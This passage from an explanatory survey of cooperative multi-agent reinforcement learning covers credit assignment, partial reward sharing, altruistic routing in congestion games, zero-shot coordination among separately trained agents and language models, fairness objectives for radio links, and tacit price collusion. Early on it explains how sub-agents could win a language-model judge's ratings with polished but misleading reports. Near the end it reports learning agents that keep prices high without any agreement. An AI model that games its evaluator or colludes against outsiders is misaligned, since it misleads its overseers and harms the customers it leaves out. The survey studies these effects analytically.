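A language model can also judge contributions directly. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* lists LLM-MCA, which uses a language model to assign credit among agents, and LAMARL, which uses one to write the reward function from a description of a robot task. In M-GRPO, a model's rating makes up half of the sub-agent's maximum reward.

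This approach is attractive because a judge can read a message and explain what was wrong with it. It needs no extra runs of the team, so it can work where the outside world makes replay impossible. In the Virginia example, the worker got no credit under the answer key for an accurate report, but a judge that knew the history could have given it credit.

A judge has only a record of what happened, so to assess how much a message contributed, it must estimate what the team would have done without that message. It may overrate a confident, well-written report, or miss a factual error because it has the same gaps in knowledge as the agent it is judging. Random errors add noise but average out over many runs, whereas a consistent preference for a certain style persists and will train the agents to write in that style.

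The weights in M-GRPO allow this. A polished but misleading report with a rating of 1 earns 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6 even if it leads the main agent to a wrong answer, while a plain report with a rating of 0.1 earns only 0.55 when it leads to the right one. Hong and colleagues warn that weighting ratings too heavily lets sub-agents pursue ratings that don't contribute to the team's success. They call the balance of 0.4 and 0.5 crucial, but the ablation experiments they describe vary other parts of the method.

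Designers can check a judge the way Chen and colleagues checked a critic, by taking a sample of tasks that allow replay and comparing the judge's ranking of alternative messages with the average scores from actual continuations. A judge that does badly on this test is unlikely to be useful elsewhere, but one that does well could still fail on tasks that don't allow replay.

### The cost of better credit, and the single agent

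The table compares a single agent trained with GRPO, a team trained on a shared score, and the same kind of team trained with the improved method. Scores are each study's average accuracy in percent, and model sizes are in billions of parameters.

| Study and task | Single agent | Team, shared score | Team, improved training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues, math, 8B, one network | 56.6 | 57.8 | 62.3 |
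| Feng and colleagues, search, 7B, one network | 42.1 | 41.5 | 42.5 |
| Feng and colleagues, search, 7B, separate networks | 42.1 | 28.0 | 43.8 |
| SHARP, search and question answering, 8B | 27.9 | 30.8 | 32.6 |
| Zhang and colleagues, math, 7B | 55.1 | 52.0 | 58.4 |
| Zhang and colleagues, math, 14B | 58.1 | 57.2 | 62.5 |

In four of the six rows, the team with a shared score did worse than the single agent. Splitting a task among several agents therefore does not help by itself, and part of the newer methods' gain comes from repairing damage done by the shared score. With the improved training, the team beat the single agent in every row, though by only 0.4 points in one of them.

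The largest reported gain over a single agent comes from *Stronger-MAS* (2025), whose method, AT-GRPO, compares only messages by the same agent at the same turn. On planning tasks, accuracy rose from 14–47% with single-agent training to 96.0–99.5%. According to Chen and colleagues, AT-GRPO scores each message immediately and continues only from the best one. This takes much less computation than replaying every alternative to the end, but it requires a checker that can grade unfinished work.

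The added computation varies widely. Dr. MAS computes separate averages but needs no extra runs. SHARP's masked replays nearly doubled the time per training batch, from 684 to 1,345 seconds, so a team with a shared reward could have trained for almost twice as many steps in the same time. More steps might not have closed the gap, because on one benchmark SHARP's accuracy rose steadily during training while the shared-reward team's fluctuated. Once trained, the SHARP team also used about 9% fewer tokens per question, 8,300 instead of 9,100.

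In the two-agent team, C3 needed less text than independent runs. Two plans with four solutions each take 10 messages, while eight complete runs take 16. Under the longer message limit, C3 used 37% fewer training tokens than MAPPO. This advantage disappears in long chains if the trainer assigns credit to every message. Testing four alternatives at each of ten points, with four continuations per alternative, takes 160 continuations per question.

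None of these scores measures what a single agent could do with the team's whole budget. Such an agent could train for longer, write a longer solution, or answer several times and choose the most common answer. Hong and colleagues' single agent had half the team's processors. Chen and colleagues gave their three teams the same number of runs but did not train a single agent for comparison.

A team can also save money by using models of different sizes for different roles. Feng and colleagues kept a 7-billion-parameter model as the verifier in their search team and gave the other two agents 3-billion-parameter models. Accuracy was nearly the same as with three of the larger models, and the estimated cost of answering the test questions fell by 42%.

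## When only some agents cooperate, or each cooperates only in part

A shared reward removes the conflict only among the agents that receive it, and a neighbor's router may not receive it. Agents can also cooperate in part, where each agent's reward gives other agents' results less weight than the agent's own.

In the earlier example of two links on one channel, suppose link 1 maximizes the total rate while link 2 maximizes its own. Link 2 always transmits, so link 1 stays silent to keep the total at 3.46. This is the highest possible total, but link 1's users get nothing. The owner of link 1 could raise the link's rate from 0 to 0.93 by going back to the selfish reward, but that would cut the total to 1.87.

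Now suppose both links cooperate in part. Each link's reward is its own rate plus s times the other link's rate, where s = 0 gives the own reward and s = 1 gives the total rate. While its partner transmits, a link gets 0.93 + 0.93s by transmitting and 3.46s by staying silent. Silence is better when

3.46s > 0.93 + 0.93s, or s > 0.93/2.53 = 0.37

Whatever the value of s, a link does better to transmit when its partner is silent. So when s is above 0.37, the stable outcomes are the same as with full sharing, and exactly one link transmits. When s is below 0.37, both transmit. Raising s from 0 to 0.36 therefore doesn't change the total, but raising it just past 0.37 nearly doubles it.

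### Selfish and altruistic drivers

With two links, the total is never worse under partial cooperation than under selfishness. In larger systems it can be, and the clearest examples come from road traffic.

The standard model, called a nonatomic congestion game, treats traffic as a flow of very many drivers, each too small to affect congestion alone. The total amount of traffic is 1, and each road has a delay ℓ(x) that depends on the amount of traffic x using it. The system objective is to minimize

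total delay = sum over roads of x × ℓ(x)

which is also the average delay, because the amount of traffic is 1. A selfish driver takes the route with the lowest delay. An altruistic driver takes the route with the lowest marginal cost, the amount by which one more driver raises the total delay:

marginal cost = ℓ(x) + x × ℓ′(x)

Here ℓ(x) is the driver's own delay, and x × ℓ′(x) is the delay the driver adds for everyone already on the road. A marginal-cost toll charges the driver x × ℓ′(x), so a selfish driver who pays it makes the same choices as an altruist. The toll is the road-traffic counterpart of a difference reward.

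Suppose drivers can choose between a wide road with a fixed delay of 1 and a narrow road with delay x, where x is the fraction of drivers who take it. Selfish drivers all take the narrow road, because its delay never exceeds 1, so the average delay is 1. If half of them took the wide road instead, the average would be 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, the lowest possible. The ratio of the selfish average to the lowest one is 4/3. The price of anarchy is the largest such ratio over a whole class of problems, and for roads whose delay rises linearly with traffic, it is also 4/3, regardless of the network's layout.

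In this example, altruists can reduce the average delay to its minimum. If half the drivers are altruistic, the selfish half takes the narrow road, where the marginal cost is then 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The altruists gain nothing by joining them, so they take the wide road, and the average delay is 0.75. On any network, if all drivers are altruistic, the equilibrium has the lowest possible total delay, so a planner who could design every car would make them all altruistic.

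### How altruists can slow traffic down

Brown (2020), in *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, shows what can go wrong when the planner designs only some of the cars. In a simple case of Brown's construction, three parallel roads have delays of 2, 2x and 1. Half the drivers may use only roads 1 and 2, perhaps because road 3 is a freeway closed to self-driving cars, while the others may use any of the three. The table shows what happens when the restricted drivers are selfish, and what can happen when they are altruistic.

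| Restricted drivers are | Road 1 (delay 2) | Road 2 (delay 2x) | Road 3 (delay 1) | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Empty | Restricted drivers, delay 1 | Other drivers, delay 1 | 1 |
| Altruistic | Restricted drivers, delay 2 | Other drivers, delay 1 | Empty | 1.5 |

In the second row, road 2 carries half the traffic, so its marginal cost is 2x + 2x = 2. That equals the marginal cost of road 1, so the altruists have no reason to leave road 1. By staying there, they make room on road 2 for selfish drivers who don't need it, because those drivers would have the same delay of 1 on road 3. The selfish drivers therefore have no reason to leave road 2.

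Because of these ties, the altruistic population also has better equilibria, with averages all the way down to 1. A small change in travel times removes these better equilibria. If road 1 takes 1.98 and road 3 takes 1.02, the only equilibrium puts every altruist on road 1, and the average is 1.49. If all drivers were selfish, the average would be 1.02.

The altruists go wrong because they calculate marginal cost as if nobody else would react. An altruist considering road 2 counts a delay of 1 for itself and another 1 for the drivers already there. But if it joined, a selfish driver could move to road 3 and lose nothing, so the real cost would be only 1. Difference rewards also assume the other agents' actions stay fixed.

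The perversity index measures the damage. It is the worst ratio, over a class of problems, of the total delay with some altruists to the total delay when everyone is selfish. Let r be the selfish share of traffic and γ the highest ratio of marginal cost to delay on any road. Brown proved that

perversity index = 1 + (γ − 1) × (the smaller of r and 1 − r)

The formula applies to series-parallel networks, which are built by joining roads end to end or side by side, when each road's delay rises at a constant or increasing rate. If the delay is a polynomial of degree p, then γ is at most p + 1. The harm is greatest when half the traffic is altruistic, and it disappears as the population becomes all selfish or all altruistic.

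| Highest power of x in the delay | Price of anarchy, all selfish | Perversity index, half altruistic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.33 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.63 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.90 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 2.15 | 3 |

With straight-line delays, the perversity index exceeds the price of anarchy, 4/3, whenever between a third and two-thirds of the traffic is altruistic. In this worst-case sense, partial altruism does more harm than selfishness. But the price of anarchy compares selfish traffic with the optimum, while the perversity index compares mixed traffic with selfish traffic, and the two worst cases usually come from different networks. In the three-road case, selfish drivers already achieve the lowest possible delay.

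The altruists also bear the loss themselves, as the cooperative radio link does. Brown uses an earlier result that, in series-parallel networks, selfish drivers are on average no slower in a mixed population than in an all-selfish one. The altruists' delay, however, can be up to γ times as long as before. The same results apply to tolls that some drivers ignore, because the drivers who respond to the toll behave like the altruists.

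### When more altruists never hurt

Hill and Brown (2024), in *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games*, found conditions that rule this harm out. If the network is series-parallel and every driver may use any route the roads make possible, then turning any number of selfish drivers into altruists never raises the total delay, though it may not lower it. The result holds when each road's delay is a polynomial in the traffic on that road, with no negative coefficients.

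The three-road case does not meet the condition that everyone may use every route. The altruists would take road 3 if they could, since its marginal cost is only 1.

Hill and Brown give another example of why every possible route must be open. Two units of traffic make a trip in two stages. The following delays reproduce the totals in their example. Each stage offers a narrow road with delay x and a wide road that always takes 1. A bypass around both stages takes 3. No driver can take both wide roads.

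If everyone is selfish, one unit can take the narrow road and then the wide one, while the other does the reverse. Everyone has a delay of 2, for a total of 4. If one unit becomes altruistic, the selfish unit can take both narrow roads and still have a delay of 1 + 1 = 2. For an altruist, a narrow road now has a marginal cost of 2, so a route with one narrow and one wide road has a marginal cost of 3, the same as the bypass. If the altruists take the bypass, the total delay rises to 5. Lifting the ban would solve the problem, because the altruists could take both wide roads with a delay of 2.

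Hill and Brown call the condition Braess-resistance, because a banned combination can make a series-parallel network behave like the one in the Braess paradox. Real cities meet these conditions only in part. Cross streets between parallel routes usually keep a network from being series-parallel, and altruists can then raise the total delay even when everyone may use every route. A planner can still use the theorem as a checklist, for example by giving altruistic cars access to the same roads as everyone else, which removes one known source of harm.

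### Altruists who get stuck

Traffic made up entirely of altruistic drivers is guaranteed to be optimal only if each driver has a negligible effect on the others. When that effect is noticeable, altruists can get stuck at a bad equilibrium, as agents with a shared reward do in the climbing game.

Suppose two drivers each have a short route and a long one. A driver's short route is a single road whose delay equals the number of cars on it. The long route is a private lane that takes 2, followed by the other driver's short road. If both take their long routes, each has a delay of 2 + 1 = 3, for a total of 6. If driver 1 alone switches to its short road, it shares that road with driver 2, so its own delay falls to 2 and driver 2's rises to 4. The total is still 6, so an altruist has no reason to switch. A selfish driver does switch, to cut its own delay. The other driver then switches too, and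 each has a delay of 1. Selfish drivers therefore reach the optimal total of 2, while altruists can remain at 6, three times the optimum.

Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011), in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, study how the worst case changes with the degree of altruism. A player's cost is (1 − α) times its own delay plus α times the total delay. For players who all have the same α and roads with straight-line delays, the price of anarchy is

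(5 + 4α)/(2 + α)

The price of anarchy, which compares the worst equilibrium with the optimum, rises from 2.5 for selfish players to 3 for full altruists, the ratio in the two-driver example. Chen and colleagues explain that altruists are more reluctant to make a change that could hurt many others, so more situations become stable, including some good ones. The price of stability, which compares the best equilibrium with the optimum, has an upper bound of 2/(1 + α), which falls from 2 to 1 as the level of altruism α rises from 0 to 1. More altruism therefore makes an excellent equilibrium available but also allows worse ones, so the outcome depends more on which equilibrium the agents reach.

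In simpler games the worst case improves as well. If every player chooses one resource from the same list, such as jobs choosing among machines, the price of anarchy is 4/(3 + α) when every player has altruism level α. When a fraction α of players is fully altruistic and the rest are selfish, Chen and colleagues found a bound of (4 − 2α)/(3 − α). Both fall from 4/3 to 1 as α rises from 0 to 1. Choosing a radio channel has roughly this form if all the radios interfere equally, so partial cooperation is safer there than in a complicated route network.

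A mixed population may also have no equilibrium in which each player makes a definite choice. Hoefer and Skopalik (2018), in *Altruism in Atomic Congestion Games*, give an example with two identical roads, three selfish drivers and one altruist. The delay on a road is 4 with one car, 8 with two, 9 with three and 11 with four. With two cars on each road, the total delay is 4 × 8 = 32. The altruist switches roads, because a three-one split lowers the total to 3 × 9 + 4 = 31. A selfish driver on the crowded road then switches to cut its own delay from 9 to 8, which restores the even split, and the cycle repeats. Four selfish drivers would have settled at two and two, and four altruists at three and one.

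Such cycles cannot occur if every delay increases linearly with traffic. Hoefer and Skopalik proved that an equilibrium then always exists, however altruistic each driver is, and that drivers will reach one if they switch one at a time to routes they prefer.

### How much of its own reward an agent can keep

The two links needed only a weight of 0.37 on each other's rate. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, ask how much of its own reward an agent can keep, in general, before cooperation breaks down. Each of n agents keeps a share k of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others:

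new reward = k × own reward + (1 − k)/(n − 1) × (sum of the others' rewards)

At k = 1/n, all agents share the same reward, the average of their individual rewards. The self-interest level is the highest k at which cooperating is an agent's best choice whatever the others do.

In the prisoner's dilemma the researchers use, a player that defects gains 1, and a player that cooperates gives its opponent 3. With reward sharing, a defector keeps a fraction k of the 1 it gains, and a cooperator gets back a fraction 1 − k of the 3 it gives. Cooperation is better when 3(1 − k) > k, or k < 3/4, so the self-interest level is 3/4.

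By the same conversion, a weight of 0.37 lets each radio link keep 1/1.37 = 73% of its own rate. The links' game does not quite fit the definition, because no amount of sharing makes silence a link's best choice when its partner is also silent. Sharing only removes the equilibrium in which both transmit.

Agents in larger groups have to share more. If a cooperator's gift of 3 is split evenly among all the other players, the self-interest level is 3/(n + 2), which is 60% for three players, 25% for ten and about 3% for 100. The level falls because there are more players to share with, while the weight on any one other player, relative to an agent's own reward, stays at 1/3.

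Players can keep more of their own rewards if they share only with those whose choices affect them. Suppose the players form a ring and each cooperator gives its 3 only to the next player. Each player's reward then depends on only one other player's choice, so it needs to share only with that player and can keep 75% of its own reward, however large the ring is. Willis and colleagues work this out for three players, where equal sharing would let each keep only 60%. They also describe an algorithm that finds the best pattern of transfers for other games.

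The scheme suits agents with different owners, because each can gain by joining. It requires a currency that all of them value equally and an agreement they cannot break. Between competing companies, such an agreement might amount to collusion.

### Learning with partly shared rewards

These calculations assume that agents find their best choices. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025), Willis, Du and colleagues tested reward sharing on agents that had to learn, using games from the Melting Pot collection. In Commons Harvest, seven agents pick apples that regrow faster when more are left in the same patch, and an emptied patch never recovers. In Clean Up, seven agents pick apples that grow only if an agent spends time cleaning a river.

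The researchers first trained selfish agents, so that they would begin with bad habits. They then lowered k in steps and continued training at each step. The table shows the group's average total reward over five runs. At k = 0.14, the agents would have a fully shared reward.

| Share kept, k | Weight on each other agent, relative to own reward | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 295 | 3,646 |
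| 0.29 | 0.4 | 540 | 4,173 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 510 | 4,613 |
| 0.22 | 0.6 | 524 | 4,289 |

In Commons Harvest, the total reward nearly doubled between k = 0.33 and k = 0.29, a jump like the one between the two links at s = 0.37. In Clean Up, it rose more gradually. The researchers estimated the self-interest level at about 0.29 in Commons Harvest and 0.25 in Clean Up. One agent in Clean Up became a full-time cleaner that picked no apples and was rewarded only through its share of the apples the others picked.

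Sharing more than this did not help. In a separate test, agents that knew the game but had never met other agents trained at one fixed level from the start. They did best at the estimated self-interest level, and better than with a fully shared reward. Five runs are too few to establish a small advantage, and the differences the table shows below the self-interest level could be due to chance. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that partial sharing is enough than that it works better than full sharing.

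Even with a fully shared reward, the seven agents in Commons Harvest fell far short of the optimum. One agent trained alone collected more apples than all seven did together. All seven would have earned more if six had stood in a corner and let one pick, but they never learned to do this.

Reward sharing did not help in a third game, Externality Mushrooms. Five agents can eat red mushrooms, which reward only the eater, or green ones, which reward everyone equally. Eating either kind makes more of it grow. Willis and colleagues found that even a selfish agent does better with green mushrooms in the long run, because others later eat the new ones and it gets a share, so the game is not the conflict between selfish and cooperative behavior that it appears to be. Agents trained from scratch ate almost only red mushrooms because they did not learn to credit green ones with these later rewards,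 a problem that changing who receives the reward does not solve.

### When a mixture beats full sharing

Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022), in *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, report a larger advantage for partial sharing. An agent's credo is a set of three weights that add up to 1:

reward = ψ × own reward + φ × its team's average + ω × the whole group's average

They trained six agents, in three teams of two, on a version of Clean Up. They tried 21 credos, running each one eight times and giving all six agents the same credo in each run. The table shows the average reward per agent for some of these credos.

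| Own reward (ψ) | Team (φ) | Whole group (ω) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 230.3 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 305.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 299.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 249.8 |

Agents that received only their own reward did worst, but adding a little self-interest to the group reward raised the average by 33%. In typical runs, four agents cleaned the river and two picked apples when the reward was fully shared, while two cleaned and four picked when agents put a weight of 0.2 on their own rewards. The credo in the second row gives another agent's apple 0.4 times the weight of one's own, which is close to the weights that worked best for Willis and colleagues.

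Full sharing rewards exactly what the researchers measured, so it cannot be a worse incentive here, and the difference must come from learning. Radke and colleagues suggest that credit assignment becomes harder as more agents share a reward, and a noise calculation supports this. In the team of 101 agents with independent contributions, an agent needs 800 trials per action under the shared reward. If its reward weights the others' contributions at 0.4, their noise variance falls to 16% of what it was, and about 130 trials are enough. This helps only with actions that change the agent's own contribution, such as picking apples. The benefit of cleaning comes through other agents' apples, so a lower weight shrinks it along with the noise, which fits the shift from cleaning to picking.

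Sharing rewards within teams of two worked almost as well as mixing them across the whole group. In a pair, one agent can clean while the other picks apples, and each agent's reward contains noise from only one partner. The teams were also fairly equal, because each cleaner shared the reward from its partner's apples.

The size of the gain is uncertain. The best of 21 settings will usually look somewhat better than it is. The shared-reward agents also had no difference rewards or other help with credit assignment, and such help might have closed the gap. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where credit is easier to assign, the fully shared reward gave the most cooperation possible. Partial sharing is therefore worth trying when agents learn poorly from the fully shared reward, but the right weights depend on the task. *Learning to Learn Group Alignment* (2023) proposes letting each agent tune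 its own credo as it learns.

### Partners that trained apart

Links trained in separate runs can fail to coordinate even though they share a reward, and so could radios or cars from two companies with the same system objective. Zero-shot coordination is the problem of working with a separately trained partner at the first meeting.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, use a game with ten levers to show how agents trained separately can fail to coordinate. Two agents each pick a lever and receive a shared reward only if they pick the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Agents that train together settle on one of the nine and get 1 every time. If two agents from separate training runs meet, their levers match only one time in nine, so they average 0.11. Both would do better to pick the 0.9 lever, because it is the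 only one with a different reward from the rest.

Other-Play trains agents to make that choice. The designer lists the symmetries of the task, which are the ways of swapping labels that leave the task unchanged, such as exchanging two levers with the same payoff. In every training episode, the program shuffles these labels separately for each agent. An agent that always picks "lever 3" then finds its partner on a random one of the nine levers, while the 0.9 lever stays where it is. In symbols, the agents maximize

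average over symmetries φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂))

where J is the expected return, π₁ and π₂ are the two agents' policies, and φ(π₂) is the second policy with its labels shuffled. Hu and colleagues proved that if one designer uses this rule, the other designer can do no better than to use it too.

In the lever game, the safe choice gives up 0.1 in reward. If two identical links on the radio channel have no way to decide who should transmit, the best they can do in a single round is the equilibrium in which both choose at random, which averages 2.37 instead of 3.46.

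Other-Play only partly solves the problem in complex tasks. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, players see one another's cards but not their own and must exchange hints. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that three Other-Play agents scored 23.98 out of 25 with the partners they had trained with, but 17.36 with agents from other training runs. The paper's own method, which discourages agents from relying on conventions about what a hint means, had a much smaller gap between the two scores.

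A simpler remedy is to reward agents for keeping their choices random during training. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) proves that, for policies small enough to write out as a table, making this reward large enough leads every training run to the same joint policy. Partners from different runs therefore do as well together as partners from the same run. With neural networks, the method achieved the best score so far for separately trained agents playing Hanabi together, but in some tasks it cannot find the best policy that treats equivalent options alike.

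Researchers usually test these methods by pairing agents from repeated runs of one program, whereas two companies would each write their own. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) varied network designs and training settings to create 11 working versions of Other-Play. In a cooperative game called Yokai, partners from the same version scored 4.89 on average and partners from different versions scored 4.85, a difference that chance could easily explain. This is encouraging, though one group of researchers wrote all the versions and tested them in a single game.

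Companies may also differ in the intermediate rewards they use to speed up training. *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings* (Powell, Yu and Tokekar, 2026) studied partners with the same final goal but different intermediate rewards in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. With such partners, agents trained on many randomly chosen sets of intermediate rewards achieved final scores 62% to 119% higher than agents trained with earlier methods. In *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026), agents watch where their partner is looking, which lets them agree on a choice during the task even when no option stands out.

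Language models can reason about an unfamiliar partner, which might make them better prepared. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a short game for two players, Alice and Bob, who share one reward. Alice sees either a cat or a dog. She can switch a light on or leave it off without penalty, or remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal himself, for a penalty of 5. She can also end the game for a reward of 1. The pair gains 10 if Bob names the right animal, loses 10 if he names the wrong one, and gains 0.5 if he declines to guess.

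A pair that has agreed on what the light means earns 10. Otherwise, the pair should remove the wall and earn 10 − 5 = 5. If Alice believes Bob will read the light her way with probability p, her expected reward from using it is 10p − 10(1 − p), which exceeds 5 only when p is above 0.75.

Many leading models used the light anyway. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, noted that neither meaning was more natural than the other, then chose "on" for cat. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, decided that "on" naturally meant dog. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy did not help. When told this, GPT-5.2 removed the wall only about 5% of the time, down from about 75%, and switched the light on for both animals.

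More capable models did not reliably do better either. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, usually removed the wall, though much stronger models did not. Among newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed it more often when they reasoned for longer, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2.

A short written rule worked better in this game. Hayler and colleagues told the models to avoid any action that relies on a convention they could swap for an equivalent one. The models then consistently removed the wall and earned 5. Across nine games, the rule reduced failures in six for Grok 4.1 Fast and five for GPT-5.2. It helped much less when models wrote a complete strategy as code before the game began.

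The rule can also make agents too cautious. They kept choosing the safe option in games where they could have developed a convention with their partners as they played. Hayler and colleagues consider this the better mistake. In the game with the light, a cautious pair earns 5 less than a pair with an agreed signal, while a pair that misreads the signal earns 20 less.

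## When the shared reward leaves people or goals out

A team can earn the highest possible shared reward and still do harm. For example, two links on one channel can reach their highest total data rate while one link's users get nothing. The shared reward may also leave out people outside the team, such as the customers of companies whose pricing programs learn to cooperate. In a group of language-model agents, every agent may have the right goal while none checks whether the group is meeting it.

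### Total rate, fair shares and the weakest link

Suppose two links take turns on one channel. Link 1 has a strong signal and a rate of 4 when it transmits, while link 2 has a weak signal and a rate of 1. If link 1 gets a share x of the time, the average rates are 4x and 1 − x, and the total is 1 + 3x. The total is highest at x = 1, when link 2 never transmits. Other objectives divide the time differently.

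| Objective | Link 1's share of time | Link 1's rate | Link 2's rate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total rate | 100% | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Total rate, with at least 0.4 for each link | 60% | 2.4 | 0.4 | 2.8 |
| Sum of the logarithms of the rates | 50% | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Lower of the two rates | 20% | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

*Foundation Model-Aided Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Wireless Random Access Network Optimization* (2026) includes the guaranteed minimum and the lowest rate among its objectives. Raising the lowest rate suits tasks such as collaborative sensing, where one slow device can hold back the whole system.

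Engineers call the third objective proportional fairness. In *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026) trace it to rate control in telecommunications. A division is proportionally fair if, for a switch to any other division, the users' percentage changes add up to zero or less. Moving from the third row to the first doubles link 1's rate (+100%) and reduces link 2's to zero (−100%). Moving from the third row to the last changes the rates by −60% and +60%.

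Raising the lowest rate can greatly reduce the other rates. If link 2 had a rate of only 0.1 when it transmitted, equalizing the rates would require giving link 2 almost 98% of the time, and both links would average about 0.1. Proportional fairness would still give each link half the time.

A single formula covers the whole range. Each user with rate x contributes

x^(1−α) / (1 − α), or log x when α = 1

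and the objective is the sum of these contributions. As *Selective Fair Scheduling over Fading Channels* (2018) sets out, α = 0 gives the total rate, α = 1 gives proportional fairness, and very large values of α give priority to the worst-off user. In the example, α = 2 gives link 1 a third of the time, for rates of 1.33 and 0.67.

Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026), in *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning*, made this sum the shared objective of a team. Their method scores an action by estimating how much it helps or hurts each agent, dividing each effect by that agent's expected return raised to the power α, and adding the results. If link 1 has a rate of 2 and link 2 has a rate of 0.5, a small gain for link 2 counts 4 times as much as the same gain for link 1 when α = 1, and 16 times as much when α = 2.

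In Commons Harvest, the apple-picking game described earlier, higher values of α generally led to more equal shares, and the total was slightly higher than for agents trained on the plain sum. In Clean Up, the total hardly improved. These small differences may be due to chance, because the plots show variation within training instead of between repeated runs. Xu and colleagues also found that performance dropped considerably when α was above 1. The training signal then depends mostly on the agents that earn least and becomes erratic if those agents explore poorly.

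A reward that looks fair can also fail because of how it is calculated. In *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-based Coordinated Spatial Reuse for Next Generation WLANs*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) simulated three Wi-Fi access points, one of them in a spot with heavy interference. They measured each access point's throughput as the fraction of time slots in which it transmitted successfully, then added the three fractions. With a shared reward that counted successful transmissions, the total reached about 1.8, but the badly placed access point got very little.

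Their second shared reward gave log(1/u) for each success, where u is the access point's own recent throughput. With natural logarithms, a success is worth 2.30 at a throughput of 0.1 and only 0.11 at 0.9. The total fell to about 1.6, and the badly placed access point still got too little. This is partly because an access point that never succeeds adds 0 to this reward, whereas it would drive a true sum of logarithms towards minus infinity.

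Yu and colleagues then added an individual penalty. Each access point lost reward when other access points' transmissions failed, and it lost more if its own power was higher or if there were more failures. The badly placed access point now did almost as well as the others, but the total was about 1.5, a sixth less than with the first reward.

### A fair reward without shared information

Neighboring radios with different owners may have no way to share a reward. Zhang, Botelho and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Dynamic Spectrum Access via Fully Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, designed a reward that depends on a radio's own record. In each time slot, a radio picks a band or stays silent, and afterwards it learns only whether its own transmission succeeded or collided with another. When there is one band, the reward is:

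- 0.096 × (1 − w) for a success
- −1.06 × w for a collision
- 0.0516 for silence, or −0.06 if the radio has been silent throughout the last 16 slots

The weight w measures how much the radio has used the band recently. A transmission in the previous slot adds 1/2 to w, one in the slot before that adds 1/4, and so on. A radio that transmits in every slot has a w close to 1, so it earns almost nothing for its successes. If it transmits in every second slot, w is 1/3 when it transmits. It then earns 0.064 for each success and 0.0516 for each silence, so taking turns earns more reward than transmitting in every slot.

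When there are several bands, a bonus rewards radios for spreading their transmissions across them. Its formula divides by the largest value among all the radios. An isolated radio could not obtain that value, but a fixed constant could replace it.

The researchers compared their radios with ordinary learners that received a reward of 3 for a success and −1 for a collision. They measured fairness with the Jain index, which is 1 when all radios get the same throughput and k/M when k of M radios share all the throughput equally. With ten radios on one band, the ordinary learners scored 0.10 because one radio monopolized the band. The new design scored 0.91 and still used 97% of the slots successfully. Over twelve combinations of radios and bands, the average index rose from 0.46 to 0.85, while throughput fell by less than 4%.

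The reward was not the only difference. The new radios also had a different learning method and a counter that repeated every 16 slots, which helped them keep to a pattern. Without the counter, average throughput fell from 0.97 to 0.62. Zhang and colleagues ran each setting only once and tuned the numbers in the reward by hand, although they used the same numbers throughout. Every radio in the comparison used the same design, so the results don't show what happens when only some owners adopt it.

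### Companies that learn to keep prices high

The users of a silenced link belong to the system that the designer is trying to improve, but the customers in *Learning Market Competition in Shared Spectrum* (Zai and Berry, 2026) have no agent and no place in any agent's reward. The paper simulates a market in which one established wireless provider has its own band and new providers share another. Customers pick the provider with the lowest delivered price, which is the fee plus a congestion cost. When one provider attracts more customers to the shared band, service gets worse for the other providers' customers too.

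Each provider is an independent Q-learning agent whose reward is its own revenue. It doesn't know how demand depends on price, but it can see everyone's choices from the last few rounds. The providers never communicate. Zai and Berry wanted to know whether the providers would still develop tacit collusion, in which companies keep prices high without an agreement.

The clearest numbers come from a version of the model with two providers and no congestion, where 1 − p customers buy at price p. Serving a customer costs nothing, so perfect competition would push the price to 0. The third column gives averages over repeated runs.

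| | Competition | Learned | Full collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices of the two providers | 0 | 0.23 and 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Revenue of each provider | 0 | 0.07 and 0.06 | 0.125 |
| Customers served in total | 1 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

The learned prices were nearly halfway to full collusion. When the providers instead chose how many customers to serve, the learned price was 0.334, almost exactly the competitive level of 0.333 for that kind of market.

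Memory seems to affect the prices agents set. In the market with congestion, price-setting agents that saw no past choices settled on the lowest price available, while agents with longer records of past choices charged more. A record lets an agent respond to a rival's price cut with a cut of its own, which makes cutting less attractive. However, a longer record also makes learning harder, so some of the high prices may reflect incomplete learning.

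None of this required a shared reward, but a reward shared by the sellers alone would make collusion the explicit goal. In the market without congestion, suppose both providers charge 0.50. Each serves 0.25 customers and earns 0.125. If one cuts its price to 0.40, it attracts all 0.60 customers and earns 0.24. A provider rewarded for its own revenue gains immediately from the cut, and only the rival's later response could deter it. If the reward is total revenue, the same cut immediately lowers it from 0.25 to 0.24. Total revenue at price p is p(1 − p), which peaks at the collusive price of 0.50.

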